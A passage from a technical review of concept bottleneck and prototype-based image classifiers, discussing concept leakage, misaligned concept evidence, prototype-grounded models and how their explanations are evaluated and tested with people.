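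*Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) comes closer to a concept bottleneck. Its method trains a sparse autoencoder together with a classifier that must reproduce a language model's decisions from a small subset of the autoencoder's features. This produces a short list of discovered concepts for the task, but the classifier doesn't compare them with a stored description of each class.

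## Whether a concept activation means what its name says

A rule such as "striped and hooved" is clear only if the number called "striped" measures stripes. Two faults can prevent this. *Misalignment* means that the activation responds to something other than the named property. If most of the striped animals in the training photographs stand on grassland, the activation for "striped" may respond to the grass and be high for a brown horse on grassland. *Leakage* means that the activation carries information about the class beyond whether the concept is present. A model might give zebras about 0.73 for "striped" and tigers about 0.95. Both values correctly indicate stripes, but the rest of the model can use the gap between them to tell the two animals apart without any other concept.

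Leakage and misalignment need different remedies. Rounding a score to 0 or 1 leaves it misaligned if it depends on grass, and a score that depends only on the animal's hide can still leak.

### How class information gets into a score

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated leakage with concepts that should have been useless. A sequentially trained model classified handwritten digits as odd or even using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on a set of digits that contained no 4s or 5s. A classifier that used only the meaning of these concepts would be right half the time, but the model was right 69 per cent of the time.

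The concept predictor never received the odd-or-even labels, but its score for "is a 4" varied with an image's distance from the boundary between 4s and other digits. This variation roughly followed the main direction in which the images differed. The second network learned to use that direction, which alone was enough to predict odd or even with 86 per cent accuracy.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) turns this into a definition:

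leakage = *I*(*y*; *ĉ* | *c*) = *H*(*y* | *c*) − *H*(*y* | *ĉ*, *c*),

where *y* is the class, *ĉ* the soft concepts, *c* the hard ones, and *H* the remaining uncertainty in bits. In the digit example the hard concepts are the same for every image, so *H*(*y* | *c*) is one full bit, and anything the soft scores reveal about odd or even counts as leakage.

A distance classifier has less freedom than a neural network, but it could use the same information. Suppose it learned the prototype (1, 0) for even digits and (0, 1) for odd ones. It would classify a digit as even whenever the activation for "is a 4" exceeded the one for "is a 5", even if the activations were only 0.02 and 0.01. Its prototype for even digits would represent them as 4s, although the data contains no 4s. With hard concepts, both activations would be 0, so every digit would be equally far from both prototypes and the classifier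 could not separate even digits from odd ones.

### What each training scheme allows

In independent training, *f* learns from the human labels, so it never learns to use stray information in the scores. In sequential training, the training does not push *g* to encode the class, but *f* can learn to use whatever information the scores contain, as happened with the digits. In joint training, the class error also adjusts *g*, which pushes it to encode the class.

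*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the joint case with two concepts and a class that is positive if either is present. With a λ of 1, the scores for the first concept already differed according to the second concept and the class. With a λ of 0.01, their distribution resembled the class's more than the concept's. The paper separates leakage about the class from leakage about other concepts. For example, a score for "striped" can also carry information about hooves.

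An incomplete list of concepts makes leakage more likely. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts, so the model may learn to encode that information in its score for grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then also change the model's hidden estimate of spread.

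If a score has become a private code between *g* and *f*, another model's *f* should not be able to use it. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this by training five models separately and exchanging their parts. In one task, the models sorted pictures of coloured shapes into five classes using ten concepts, such as "red" and "circle". The figures are in per cent:

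| λ | Accuracy with its own *f* | Accuracy with another model's *f* | Concept values that match the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.5 |
| 0.1 | 100.0 | 26.1 | 56.6 |
| 0.01 | 99.6 | 20.5 | 51.6 |

When the concepts were given little weight, the models classified almost perfectly even though their concept values were close to random, so the problem could not be detected from class accuracy alone. On the bird photographs, with a λ of 1, exchanging parts lowered accuracy only from 70.7 to 70.2 per cent, so this kind of leakage seems to be small when the concept labels are complete and carry enough weight.

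As a remedy, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez also tried training one *g* with five different *f*s and hiding a random fifth of the concepts from each, so that a private code has to work for all five at once. With a λ of 0.1, this raised accuracy after an exchange from 26.1 to 48.6 per cent, which is still poor.

The exchange test can miss misalignment. If every pair of wings in the training photographs appears against a blue sky, all five models may learn to treat blue as evidence of wings, and exchanging their parts would then not reduce performance.

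### What rounding removes

Hard concepts remove the fractions and therefore the leakage seen in the digits. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports the same pattern on artificial data whose concepts were unrelated to the class: soft models classified well, while hard ones fell to about 50 per cent. Park trained models on shuffled concept labels, which should leave a bottleneck without leakage at chance. The hard model stayed at or near chance, as did Park's own model with concept profiles. A "label-free" model, which learns its concepts without human labels, stayed almost as accurate as before. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) similarly notes that bottlenecks trained on random words still do much better than chance.

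Whether rounding stops all leakage depends on how *f* was trained. A list of 112 hard concepts can take 2¹¹² values, and fewer than 8 bits are enough to identify one of 200 species, so a pattern of small errors could in principle reveal the species. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless hard concepts captured more about the digits than one might expect, and concluded that leakage may always be a risk. Parisini and colleagues hold that hard models cannot leak by definition, but they use the term only for independently trained models, in which *f* is trained on true concept values and so cannot learn what the errors mean. Rounding a jointly trained model gives a weaker assurance. In the Memory Reasoner, the selector also remains a side channel, because rounding does not affect it.

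None of this affects misalignment. If grass produces a score of 0.9 for "striped", rounding turns it into a 1.

### Whether there is a bottleneck at all

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that leakage follows from how these models are defined. The training penalty requires each score to contain enough information to predict its concept, but doesn't prevent it from containing other information. In the worst case, a single score could encode the whole image and still satisfy the penalty.

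This also undermines corrections. To mark hooves as present, a person has to replace the model's score with one that stands for "present", but no such value exists if the score also varies with things other than hooves. In this view, the percentiles that Koh and colleagues substituted were a workaround for the missing value.

The paper's *Minimal Concept Bottleneck Model* adds a third term to the training objective to reduce *I*(*Z*ⱼ; *X* | *C*ⱼ), the information about the image *X* that remains in score *Z*ⱼ once the true concept *C*ⱼ is known. For a yes-or-no concept, this amounts to penalising the squared distance between the score and a fixed target of 3 if the concept is present or −3 if it is absent. Random noise added to the scores during training makes small leftover differences harder for the model to use. A correction then has a defined meaning, because the model was trained on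 scores close to 3 or −3.

The targets come from the concept labels, so any ambiguity in the labels carries over to the new term. If stripes and grass always occur together, giving every patch of grass a stripes score of 3 satisfies the term perfectly.

### Correct concepts based on the wrong evidence

A concept label can indicate that an image shows stripes, but not where they are. All three training schemes use such labels and can therefore produce misaligned concepts. Labels copied from a whole class are worse, because a zebra with hidden feet is still labeled as having feet, and the concept predictor can match that label only by using other evidence. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez add that labels can be noisy, and that the meaning of words like "large" or "damaged" depends on the task.

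Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, tested whether a concept's score is based on the part of the image that shows the concept. For each concept present in a 224 by 224 pixel image, they made a GradCAM heat map of the concept's score and drew a 90 by 90 pixel square around the map's highest point. They counted the score as well placed if the square touched the region that annotators had marked for the concept. In one example, a model correctly recognised a lamp's shade, but its heat map peaked on the stem.

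Their own model, EA-CBM, maps the evidence for each concept and averages the map to get the concept's score. It is also trained with masks that show where each concept appears. When they removed the training objectives that use the masks, the share of well-placed bird concepts fell from 98.4 to 17.8 per cent. Species accuracy hardly changed, and neither did the quality of the concept predictions, which went from 32.0 to 32.8 on a scale of 100. Across six datasets, the share of well-placed concepts fell by 35 to 81 points. Concept accuracy is therefore a poor test of alignment, because a model can predict its concepts about as well whether or not its evidence is in the right place.

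The heat maps have their own weaknesses, and the square counts some near misses as correct. Yan and colleagues therefore also covered the marked region and checked whether the concept's score dropped. In EA-CBM, the score dropped by an average of 0.20 to 3.26 standard deviations, depending on the dataset, while covering other regions lowered it by at most 0.21. With masks for only 5 per cent of the training images, EA-CBM placed concepts more accurately than every other model in the comparison.

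In the same comparison, the Minimal Concept Bottleneck Model located its evidence less well than an ordinary sequential bottleneck on five of the six datasets, scoring 36.0 per cent against 56.2 per cent on the birds. Restricting how much information a concept score can carry evidently doesn't make it respond to the right part of the image. *Clarity* (2026) also reports that bottleneck models can keep high accuracy despite substantial misalignment, and proposes a measure that combines accuracy, sparsity and the precision of the concepts.

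### When the list lacks a concept

A set of concepts can also conflict with a network's own representation because the set is missing a concept. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with someone who believes the Earth is flat and describes every position by its distances from the North and South Poles. This person expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks. A traveller who descends towards the Earth's centre gets closer to both poles, which makes no sense to this person until they add depth as a concept.

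The paper looks for such conflicts by comparing concept directions. Take two named concepts, *r* and *l*, and a direction *j* that a sparse autoencoder discovered in the same network. The three are *frustrated* if

sign(*Z*ᵣₗ) ≠ sign(*S*ᵣⱼ · *S*ₗⱼ),

where *Z*ᵣₗ is the similarity between the named concepts and *S* is the similarity of each to the discovered direction. The two polar distances oppose each other, so *Z* is negative. Depth opposes both of them, and the product of two negative numbers is positive, so the signs differ.

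The result depends on the similarity measure. In 50 simulations of each kind of Earth, frustration was significantly higher on the round one when the measure gave more weight to differences that change the prediction (*p* = 0.005). With ordinary geometric similarity, the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.12).

A prototype classifier would handle the traveller badly. If one prototype required "near the North Pole, far from the South Pole" and another required the reverse, a position deep inside the Earth would fit neither. The distances to the prototypes would show the poor fit but not its cause. Both concept activations could be accurate, and the fault would be that the list of concepts doesn't include depth.

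### Defining a concept by example images

Example images might determine what a concept score responds to if the concept's name doesn't. *CoProNN* (Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann, 2024) uses such images to explain the decisions of an already trained classifier. A text-to-image model generates pictures from a description such as "white animal with black stripes". The method runs these pictures, some random ones and the photograph being classified through the classifier, then finds the photograph's nearest neighbours among the pictures in the last layer. The activation for a concept is the share of these neighbours that belong to it, so if 6 of the 8 nearest pictures illustrate black stripes on white, the activation is 0.75.

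The method failed with generic pictures. Chiaburu and colleagues took images of "striped", "dotted" and "chequered" from Broden, a standard collection, and used them to explain predictions for five animals. "Striped" ranked first every time, even for cheetahs and turtles. Broden's striped images showed tigers, fish and other animals, while its dotted and chequered images showed clothing, materials and computer drawings, so the "striped" activation was probably closer to a score for "animal". The explanations for zebras looked almost perfect, with a similarity of 0.998 to the expected answer. The fault showed only on animals without stripes, such as the cheetah, where the similarity was 0.12.

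All five animals scored above 0.91 with descriptions written for the task. But each animal had its own description, and "white animal with black stripes" comes close to defining a zebra. The result shows that a classifier places zebras near pictures that resemble zebras, but not that it has a concept of stripes.

*HyperPg* (Li, Rudolf and colleagues, 2024) uses the examples during training instead. Its classifier, HyperPgNet, learns several prototypes for each concept (300 for 30 bird concepts). Each prototype consists of a direction, a typical similarity μ and a spread σ, and it responds most to patches whose cosine similarity to the direction is near μ. Masks from a segmentation model show which pixels belong to each concept.

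An extra penalty, "Right for the Right Concept", is meant to stop a prototype from responding to pixels outside its concept's mask. The printed formula penalises the pixels inside the mask instead, so the working version presumably inverts it. Without the penalty, a prototype for a bird's white head also responded to other bright areas of the body. With it, the response stayed mainly on the head, but accuracy fell from 76.5 to 74.1 per cent on the birds and from 88.6 to 81.2 per cent on 196 classes of car.

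Some of the lost accuracy may have come from evidence outside the named parts, in which case the penalty worked as intended. The penalty may also have made training harder. EA-CBM's masks lowered its accuracy on the birds by only 0.3 points, so alignment doesn't have to reduce accuracy much.

### Prototype-Grounded Concept Models

*Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot et al., 2026) presents a model in which every concept prediction passes through a stored picture that a person can inspect. The model works in four steps.

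1. A segmentation model cuts the image into parts and masks everything else. For faces, the parts are skin, hair, lips and nose.
2. An encoder turns each part *x* into a vector *z*. A *prototype selector* compares *z* with the vector *e*ⱼ of every visual prototype and computes weights that add up to 1:

   *q*(*j* | *x*) = exp(sim(*z*, *e*ⱼ)) / Σₖ exp(sim(*z*, *e*ₖ)).

3. A *concept alignment table* holds a picture and a list of concept probabilities π for each prototype. The part's probability for concept *c* is the weighted average Σⱼ *q*(*j* | *x*) π_jc, which the model rounds to 0 or 1.
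4. A final network predicts the class from the hard concepts of all the parts.

For a piece of a zebra's flank, with invented numbers, the table might look like this:

| Picture | Weight for this part | striped | spotted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra hide | 0.7 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Tiger hide | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Leopard hide | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Result for the part | | 0.88 | 0.11 |

Each row is a visual prototype, and its probabilities form a concept prototype for one kind of image part. Each column defines a concept. Here "striped" means "looks like the zebra hide or looks like the tiger hide", just as Colamonaco and colleagues define "red" as "looks like *x*₁ or looks like *x*₂". In their trained face model, the pictures for "brown hair" included different hairstyles, which shows that hairstyle doesn't matter to that concept.

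"Looks like" means that a part resembles one stored picture more than it resembles the others. Because the weights always add up to 1, a part that resembles none of the pictures still gets the concepts of the closest one. The model in the table above would label a patch of gravel as striped or spotted unless it also stored a prototype with neither property.

The training objective rewards correct concepts and correct classes, and penalises the squared pixel difference between a part and its prototype's picture. It also rewards spreading the weights over several prototypes, so that the selector doesn't narrow to a few too early.

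The restriction to a fixed set of pictures costs little accuracy compared with a standard bottleneck. These are averages over three runs, in per cent, and the concept figures give equal weight to images with and without each concept:

| | Concepts, standard | Concepts, prototype-grounded | Task, standard | Task, prototype-grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits (ColorMNIST+) | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.6 | 99.7 |
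| Faces (CelebA) | 81.3 | 78.5 | 84.0 | 83.0 |
| Birds (CUB) | 89.9 | 90.0 | 63.6 | 63.4 |

Only the face data shows a clear loss, of 2.8 points on concepts. Adding prototypes raises accuracy, but someone has to inspect them all, and the face model already has 120.

In all these runs, the final step from concepts to class was an ordinary neural network, so the table explains the concepts but not the class prediction. A distance classifier or a set of rules could replace that network, and each class would then have a prototype with pictures illustrating every entry.

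### Repairing a concept by hand

People can also edit the table. Colamonaco and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 30 per cent of the 3s as 1s and 30 per cent of the 4s as 8s in the coloured-digit training data. Some prototypes then paired a picture of one digit with the name of another. Correcting those entries raised concept accuracy on clean test images from 92.8 to 97.8 per cent, and deleting the faulty prototypes raised it from 92.9 to 96.9. Neither repair required retraining. A standard bottleneck has no such entries, so a person could only correct its mistakes image by image.

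Correcting one concept for a single image can also change the other concepts. If someone marks a part as striped, the model can drop every prototype without stripes, and the other concepts are then based on the prototypes that remain. This helped a great deal on the bird images, whose concepts are strongly correlated, but on the face images it worked better to change only the corrected concept.

The digit case is easy to repair because anyone can see that a picture of a 3 isn't a 1. Misalignment like the grassland case would be harder to find, because a picture of zebra hide with some grass at its edge looks like a correct entry for "striped" whether the encoder responds to the hide or the grass.

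### What the safeguards guarantee

The selector's weights come from a neural network's measure of similarity, so these models have the same problem as part prototypes, where a network and a person can judge the same two patches by different properties. Colamonaco and colleagues added several safeguards that reduce this problem.

A learned vector may hold information that its picture doesn't show. *Re-encoding* ensures that a prototype contains only what is in its pixels: the model decodes each vector into a picture, encodes that picture again, and uses only the result. The encoder may still use those pixels differently than a person would. For example, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that a network can rely on traces of JPEG compression that people barely notice.

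Decoded pictures can be blurry or unrealistic, so halfway through training the model replaces each one with the most similar part of a real training image and keeps that picture from then on. But the encoder continues to learn after the replacement, so the properties that make another part "similar" to the picture can still change.

*Masking* gives the strongest assurance. If the segmentation model cuts the zebra out cleanly, the grass pixels can't contribute to the concepts predicted for that part, which rules out the grassland error. Masking doesn't prevent confusions within a part, such as responding to black-and-white colouring instead of stripes. The segmentation model also works from the whole image, so the outline it draws could carry some information from outside the part.

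The bird results do not test most of this. For the birds, the model treated the whole unsegmented image as one part, so masking removed nothing. Its inputs were lists of numbers from a separately trained network rather than photographs, and the prototypes were lists of the same kind. Re-encoding such a list can't ensure that a prototype contains only what a person would see in a picture. The nearly equal bird accuracies show that a limited set of prototypes is enough to predict the concepts, but not whether visible evidence for each concept would be enough.

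In Yan and colleagues' comparison, the method's evidence was less accurately located than a sequential bottleneck's on all six datasets. On the face dataset, the method scored 73.0 per cent and the bottleneck 85.9, even though the method's segmentation model had been trained on the region masks. However, Yan and colleagues had adapted the method to a different base network and took its heat maps from a later layer than the bottleneck's, so the scores aren't strictly comparable.

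## How the explanations are tested

A concept prototype can use accurately named concepts and still be a poor explanation. Its rule may be wrong, or the model may not follow it. A few wrong activations may change the answer, and people may misread the result. Each of these problems needs its own test, and most designs have been tested for only some of them.

### Recovering known rules

The most direct test of a learned rule is to compare it with the correct one, which requires a task whose rules people already know, such as adding the digits shown in two pictures. For example, five rules cover a sum of 4, one for each possible pair of digits: 0 and 4, 1 and 3, 2 and 2, 3 and 1, and 4 and 0. Each rule requires one digit in each picture and forbids the other nine in that picture. Debot and colleagues found that the Memory Reasoner learned all the true rules in every run, both for addition and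 for deciding whether a coloured digit is odd or even.

The memory could hold every true rule and still contain false ones, because it had room for 20 rules per sum and no sum needs more than 10. However, Debot and colleagues also verified that the model never gives a sum when it has marked two different digits as present in the same picture. Any rule that passes this check must require at least nine of the ten digits to be absent from each picture, so the memory can't have contained a rule that always holds.

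Both tasks are easier than most real ones because the list of concepts is complete and the digits are easy to recognise. The training method also matters. When Debot and Marra trained a Memory Reasoner differently, it failed to learn the right rules for addition.

No list of true rules exists for the faces, birds and reviews, so Debot and colleagues judged the learned rules by reading them. In one of their examples, a review is negative if the food, the ambience and the noise level are all "not good". That rule is sensible, but reading rules one at a time can miss conflicts between them, such as the overlap between "negative" and "positive" rules in the review model.

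### Adding rules during training

People can also write rules and add them to the memory. To test this, Debot and colleagues trained a model on addition with a memory too small to hold all the true rules, so it learned different ones. Midway through training, they added some true rules. In every run, the model learned to select the new rules for the digit pairs they fit, and its own rules eventually turned into true ones. For example, after they added "the sum is 8 if the pictures show 3 and 5", a learned rule became "the sum is 8 if both pictures show 4".

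This works because a rule that covers several digit pairs tends not to use the concepts on which those pairs differ. Once an added rule covers some of the pairs, the learned rule can become specific to the rest.

In this test, the people adding rules knew the complete answer. In medicine, an expert might add a rule that is wrong, or one that depends on a concept the model often fails to detect. The selector could then learn never to pick that rule, which would remain readable in the memory but have no effect on any prediction.

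Debot and colleagues also suggest editing learned rules to remove biases, for example by preventing a concept from having a positive role. But a selector that receives the image could still use that concept.

### Whether a prototype describes the network

A PCX prototype summarises how a trained network reaches a class, so there is no correct version to compare it with. In *Understanding the Extra Ordinary*, Dreyer and colleagues use five measures instead:

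- **Faithfulness:** They set the most relevant concepts in the nearest prototype to zero, one after another, and measure how far the class score falls. A larger fall is better.
- **Stability:** They compute five prototypes from each of several subsets of the data, match the prototypes across subsets, and measure their cosine similarity.
- **Sparseness:** They compare the sizes of a prototype's entries with a vector whose entries are all equal. The less similar the two are, the sparser the prototype.
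- **Coverage:** They compute eight prototypes for eight related classes, such as kinds of cat, and count how often a new image's relevances are assigned to the right one.
- **Outlier detection:** They measure how well a low likelihood identifies images from other related classes. Guessing scores 50.

Despite its name, this kind of coverage mainly tests whether prototypes discriminate between classes, not whether every member of a class has one nearby.

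The table compares prototypes made of relevances with prototypes made of activations. The relevances come from layer-wise relevance propagation, and the activations are each channel's maximum. In each cell, the score for relevances comes first:

| | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 12.2 / 11.9 | 14.2 / 12.5 | 7.4 / 6.3 |
| Stability | 91.7 / 99.3 | 90.6 / 99.2 | 96.1 / 99.1 |
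| Sparseness | 37.1 / 7.1 | 36.6 / 4.9 | 37.0 / 9.8 |
| Coverage | 56.4 / 27.5 | 66.5 / 39.5 | 71.3 / 36.1 |
| Outlier detection | 70.9 / 54.3 | 78.8 / 57.7 | 82.8 / 57.3 |

Relevances are much better at separating related classes. Their advantage in faithfulness, the most direct test of whether a prototype describes the network, is small (0.3 points on VGG-16). The test is imperfect because setting a concept to zero can produce a combination of activations that did not occur in training, so the class score may fall for reasons unrelated to the concept's importance.

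Activations are more stable, but stability alone is weak evidence that an explanation is useful, because a prototype that was identical for every class would be perfectly stable without explaining any of the classifier's decisions.

The sparseness scores are also easy to overrate. They appear to be one minus the cosine similarity, times 100. If *s* out of *n* concepts shared all the relevance equally, the similarity would be √(*s*/*n*), so a score of 37.1 corresponds to about 40 per cent of the concepts sharing it, and a score of 7.1 to about 86 per cent. The relevance prototypes are sparser, but they still spread relevance over many concepts, so showing only the top two leaves out a good deal.

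Dreyer and colleagues also varied the number of prototypes per class. More prototypes improved coverage, outlier detection and sparseness but reduced stability. Faithfulness hardly changed, although one might expect a prototype closer to the image to describe the prediction better.

These measures don't test whether a concept has the right name. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) examined how much the names depend on the labelled photographs used to assign them. They used two photo collections to find directions for the same 32 concepts in one scene-recognition network. The directions identified their concepts well, with an average AUC above 85 per cent, but the two directions for each concept were almost at right angles on average (cosine similarity 0.078).

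Both directions can be useful, because a layer with hundreds of units offers many ways to separate pictures with a concept from pictures without it. But it is harder to claim that either is *the* direction for that concept in the network. Ramaswamy and colleagues also named each of 123 units after the concept that best matched its response, once with each collection. The two names were very different for 60 of the units, one of which was named "pool table" with one collection and "horse" with the other.

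### The 2025 evaluation of part prototypes

The broadest recent set of measures is for part prototypes. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, used 22 metrics, 13 of them new, to compare ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net. The metrics fall into five groups:

- **Output completeness** tests whether the highlighted region contains everything that matters to a prototype. The test adds noise outside the region and checks whether the match changes.
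- **Continuity** tests whether a prototype's response survives small changes to the whole image, such as brightness, blur and JPEG compression.
- **Contrastivity** measures how much prototypes differ from one another.
- **Covariate complexity** measures how well a prototype's highlighted region matches the object or one of its labelled parts.
- **Compactness** counts how many prototypes the model uses and how many class weights are zero or negative.

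PIP-Net had the best overall results. On a typical bird photograph, about 68 of its prototypes were noticeably active, compared with about 1,348 of ProtoPNet's 2,000. PIP-Net's prototypes also differed more from one another and changed less when the image changed slightly.

Even so, none of the three models reliably used one prototype for one part of an object. A prototype could look coherent in one photograph but match several different parts across the test set. Schlinge and colleagues also trained the models to predict visible attributes of animals, but could hardly recognise concepts such as a zebra's stripes in the prototypes. High scores for compactness and contrastivity therefore don't guarantee that a person can tell what a prototype represents.

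The ranking applies to models trained under a shared set-up, which left them less accurate on birds and cars than in their original papers. PIP-Net also used a coarser grid than its designers intended.

Several of these measures could be adapted to concept prototypes. Compactness would be the number of relevant concepts in a rule, and contrastivity would be the number of entries on which two classes differ. A continuity test could check whether the value for "striped" stays at 0.9 after the photograph is saved as a JPEG, which would test for the compression problem that Hoffmann and colleagues found in ProtoPNet.

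### Errors in the concept activations

Zhang and colleagues tested how robust their distance classifier is to wrong concepts. They left the trained classifier unchanged and corrupted up to 50 per cent of the concept activations in each test image. They replaced each corrupted activation with a random value on the other side of 0.5, so 0.9 for "striped" might become 0.3. They repeated this 100 times for each dataset.

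Accuracy fell for both the distance classifier and logistic regression as noise increased. The distance classifier was more accurate on all three datasets, especially at moderate and high noise. Zhang and colleagues suggest that comparing the whole concept vector with a template makes single errors less likely to decide the outcome. But both classifiers are linear, so the difference must come from the weights.

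Suppose nine hard concepts separate two classes, and each is wrong in 20 per cent of images, independently of the others. With equal weights, the classifier is wrong only if at least five concepts are wrong, which happens in about 2 per cent of images. If logistic regression instead gives one concept a weight of 9 and the others a weight of 1, that concept always decides the class because its weight is greater than the other eight combined. The classifier is then wrong whenever that concept is, in 20 per cent of images.

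More generally, if all concepts are equally reliable and their errors are independent, resistance to noise depends on

Σ|*w*ₖ| / √(Σ*w*ₖ²),

where *w*ₖ is the weight that concept *k* has in the comparison between two classes. This ratio is largest when all the weights are equal, as they are in the distance classifier for the concepts on which two prototypes differ.

The test favours equal weights because it corrupts every concept equally often. In real photographs, some concepts are wrong more often than others, and only logistic regression can learn to rely less on those. Real errors also tend to occur together, for example in poor light. The test shows that the distance classifier is more robust to random errors, but it may not be more robust to the errors that occur with real photographs.

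Some information remains even with 50 per cent noise. If a concept is present and its activation is 1, the activation stays at 1 half of the time and drops to an average of 0.25 the other half. The overall average is about 0.63, which is still on the correct side of 0.5.

### Corrections needed to fix a mistake

Zhang and colleagues also counted how many concepts had to change before a misclassified image received the right class. At each step, their procedure changes the concept with the largest *gain*:

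gain = |∂*f*/∂*c*ₖ| × |*c*ₖ* − *c*ₖ|,

where *f* is the score of the right class, *c*ₖ is the concept's activation and *c*ₖ* is its target value. In the distance classifier, the first factor is always 1, so the procedure starts with the concept that fits the right class's prototype worst. In logistic regression, the first factor is the size of the concept's weight.

Logistic regression needed slightly fewer corrections than the distance classifier, also because of its weights. A heavily weighted concept can change the answer by itself, which hurts when the concept is wrong but helps when someone corrects it. When the procedure ranked concepts by weight alone, logistic regression needed more corrections than in either of these cases.

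The procedure can make unnecessary corrections, although Zhang and colleagues describe the result as the minimal set of changes. Suppose a zebra has activations of 0.4 for stripes, 0.1 for hooves and 0.8 for a mane, and 0 for everything else. It is at distance 1.7 from the zebra prototype and 1.5 from the horse prototype, so the model labels it a horse. The procedure first corrects hooves, which has the largest gain, at 0.9. This reduces both distances by 0.9, so the label stays the same. The second correction, to stripes, changes the label to zebra and would have been enough on its own.

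A more serious limitation is that the target values don't come from the image's labels. For the distance classifier, they come from the prototype of the right class. If the model mistakes a chestnut horse for a tiger, and the horse prototype has a 0 for orange fur, the procedure may "correct" the image's value for orange fur from 0.8 to 0, even though the horse is orange.

The count therefore measures how far a mistake is from the boundary with the right class, not how many mistakes a person could fix by entering the true concepts, as in the x-ray experiment by Koh and colleagues. Debot and colleagues report that correcting concepts consistently raised the Memory Reasoner's accuracy, by about as much as in competing models.

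### Guessing what a model predicted

There seems to be no published study of whether people understand prototypes made of named concepts. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Debot and colleagues report one. The closest evidence comes from studies of part prototypes and of concept bottleneck models without prototypes.

In a common test, people guess a model's prediction from its explanation. Ma and colleagues chose ten bird photographs and showed people the explanations for the model's two top-ranked species, without the probabilities. People picked the predicted species 62.1 per cent of the time with ProtoConcepts and 51.5 per cent with ProtoPNet. The difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.003), but ProtoPNet's score was not significantly better than chance (*p* = 0.29). Because the test used only ten photographs, the result may partly depend on which ones the researchers chose.

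Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, asked three separate questions about models trained on birds, cars, and a set of cats, dogs and similar animals. Is the prototype a clear and relevant part of the object? Does it look like the part of the new image that the model matches it with? Can a person guess the model's decision from its ten most active prototypes? The results are in per cent:

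| | Clear prototypes | Matches that look similar | Decisions guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5 | 40.4 | 96.0 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3 | 35.0 | 89.9 |
| SPARROW | 51.8 | 36.7 | 85.4 |
| ProtoTree | 89.6 | 35.0 | not tested |
| TesNet | 95.2 | 43.0 | 92.9 |
| ProtoPool | 61.1 | 31.7 | 48.8 |

People correctly guessed 96 per cent of ProtoPNet's decisions, although they judged only 40 per cent of its matches to be similar. The display showed each prototype's class number and relative confidence, so people could pick the class with the most and strongest matches without understanding the pictures.

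This probably also explains much of the gap between 96.0 per cent here and 51.5 per cent in Ma and colleagues' test of the same kind of model. Davoodi and colleagues also used only images for which the top ten prototypes led to the same decision as the full set. For ProtoPool, 12 per cent of decisions on the birds met this condition.

A model can be accurate even when its matches look wrong. A version of TesNet with one prototype for each of seven animal classes reached about 88 per cent accuracy, but its prototypes bore little resemblance to the parts they matched. This is possible because a correct classification only requires an image to be closer to the right prototype than to the others. Concept prototypes trained to discriminate between classes can have the same problem.

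Researchers can also ask people to guess the class from its prototypes. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues showed 15 people prototypes for ten everyday classes, such as toaster and airliner. The participants identified the class 98 per cent of the time from ProtoPNet's prototypes and 55 per cent from ProtoTree's, many of which aren't specific to one class. Yet only 27 per cent of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20 per cent of ProtoTree's were rated useful by everyone.

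This test would be too easy to be informative if the concepts were named, because anyone could guess "zebra" from "striped, hooved, maned", even if the model didn't use those concepts as their names suggest.

### How many concepts people can use

Long lists of concepts cause problems even when every name is clear. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this with 125 people. With 8 concepts to look for, participants recognised 71.7 per cent of those in an image, but with 32 they recognised only 56.8 per cent. Most wanted no more than 32 concepts in an explanation.

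The Memory Reasoner's rule for the Laysan albatross has about 80 relevant concepts, and each bird prototype in the distance classifier has 312 entries. Showing only the entries equal to 1 would shorten the prototype but hide the 0s, which count just as much.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that concepts helped people little or not at all in predicting a model's output. Participants were right 64.8 per cent of the time with eight concepts and 60.0 per cent of the time with example images, and individual scores varied widely. The study's explanations used weighted sums, with entries such as "+4.2 bed" and "−1.5 coffee table". A prototype of ones and zeros may be easier to use, but that would need to be tested separately.

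In the user study for *Clarity*, people saw only a model's concepts and judged whether the model was right. The display showed up to 70 concepts, with supporting ones in green and opposing ones in red. Models that relied on a few relevant concepts produced cleaner displays, while others produced a mixture of concepts that made their decisions look arbitrary.

Discovered concepts need a further test because someone has to name them. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes a study in which 72 people looked for the image that didn't belong in a group and tried to name concepts in one or two words. They could answer "no pattern" if they saw nothing in common. In *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026), people checked whether an image showed a named concept and whether one concept was an example of another. Some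 of the questions about pairs of concepts used randomly chosen names, which helps show whether people would accept almost any name. Such tests show whether a name fits the images, but not whether the concept affects the prediction.

### Concepts as help with a decision

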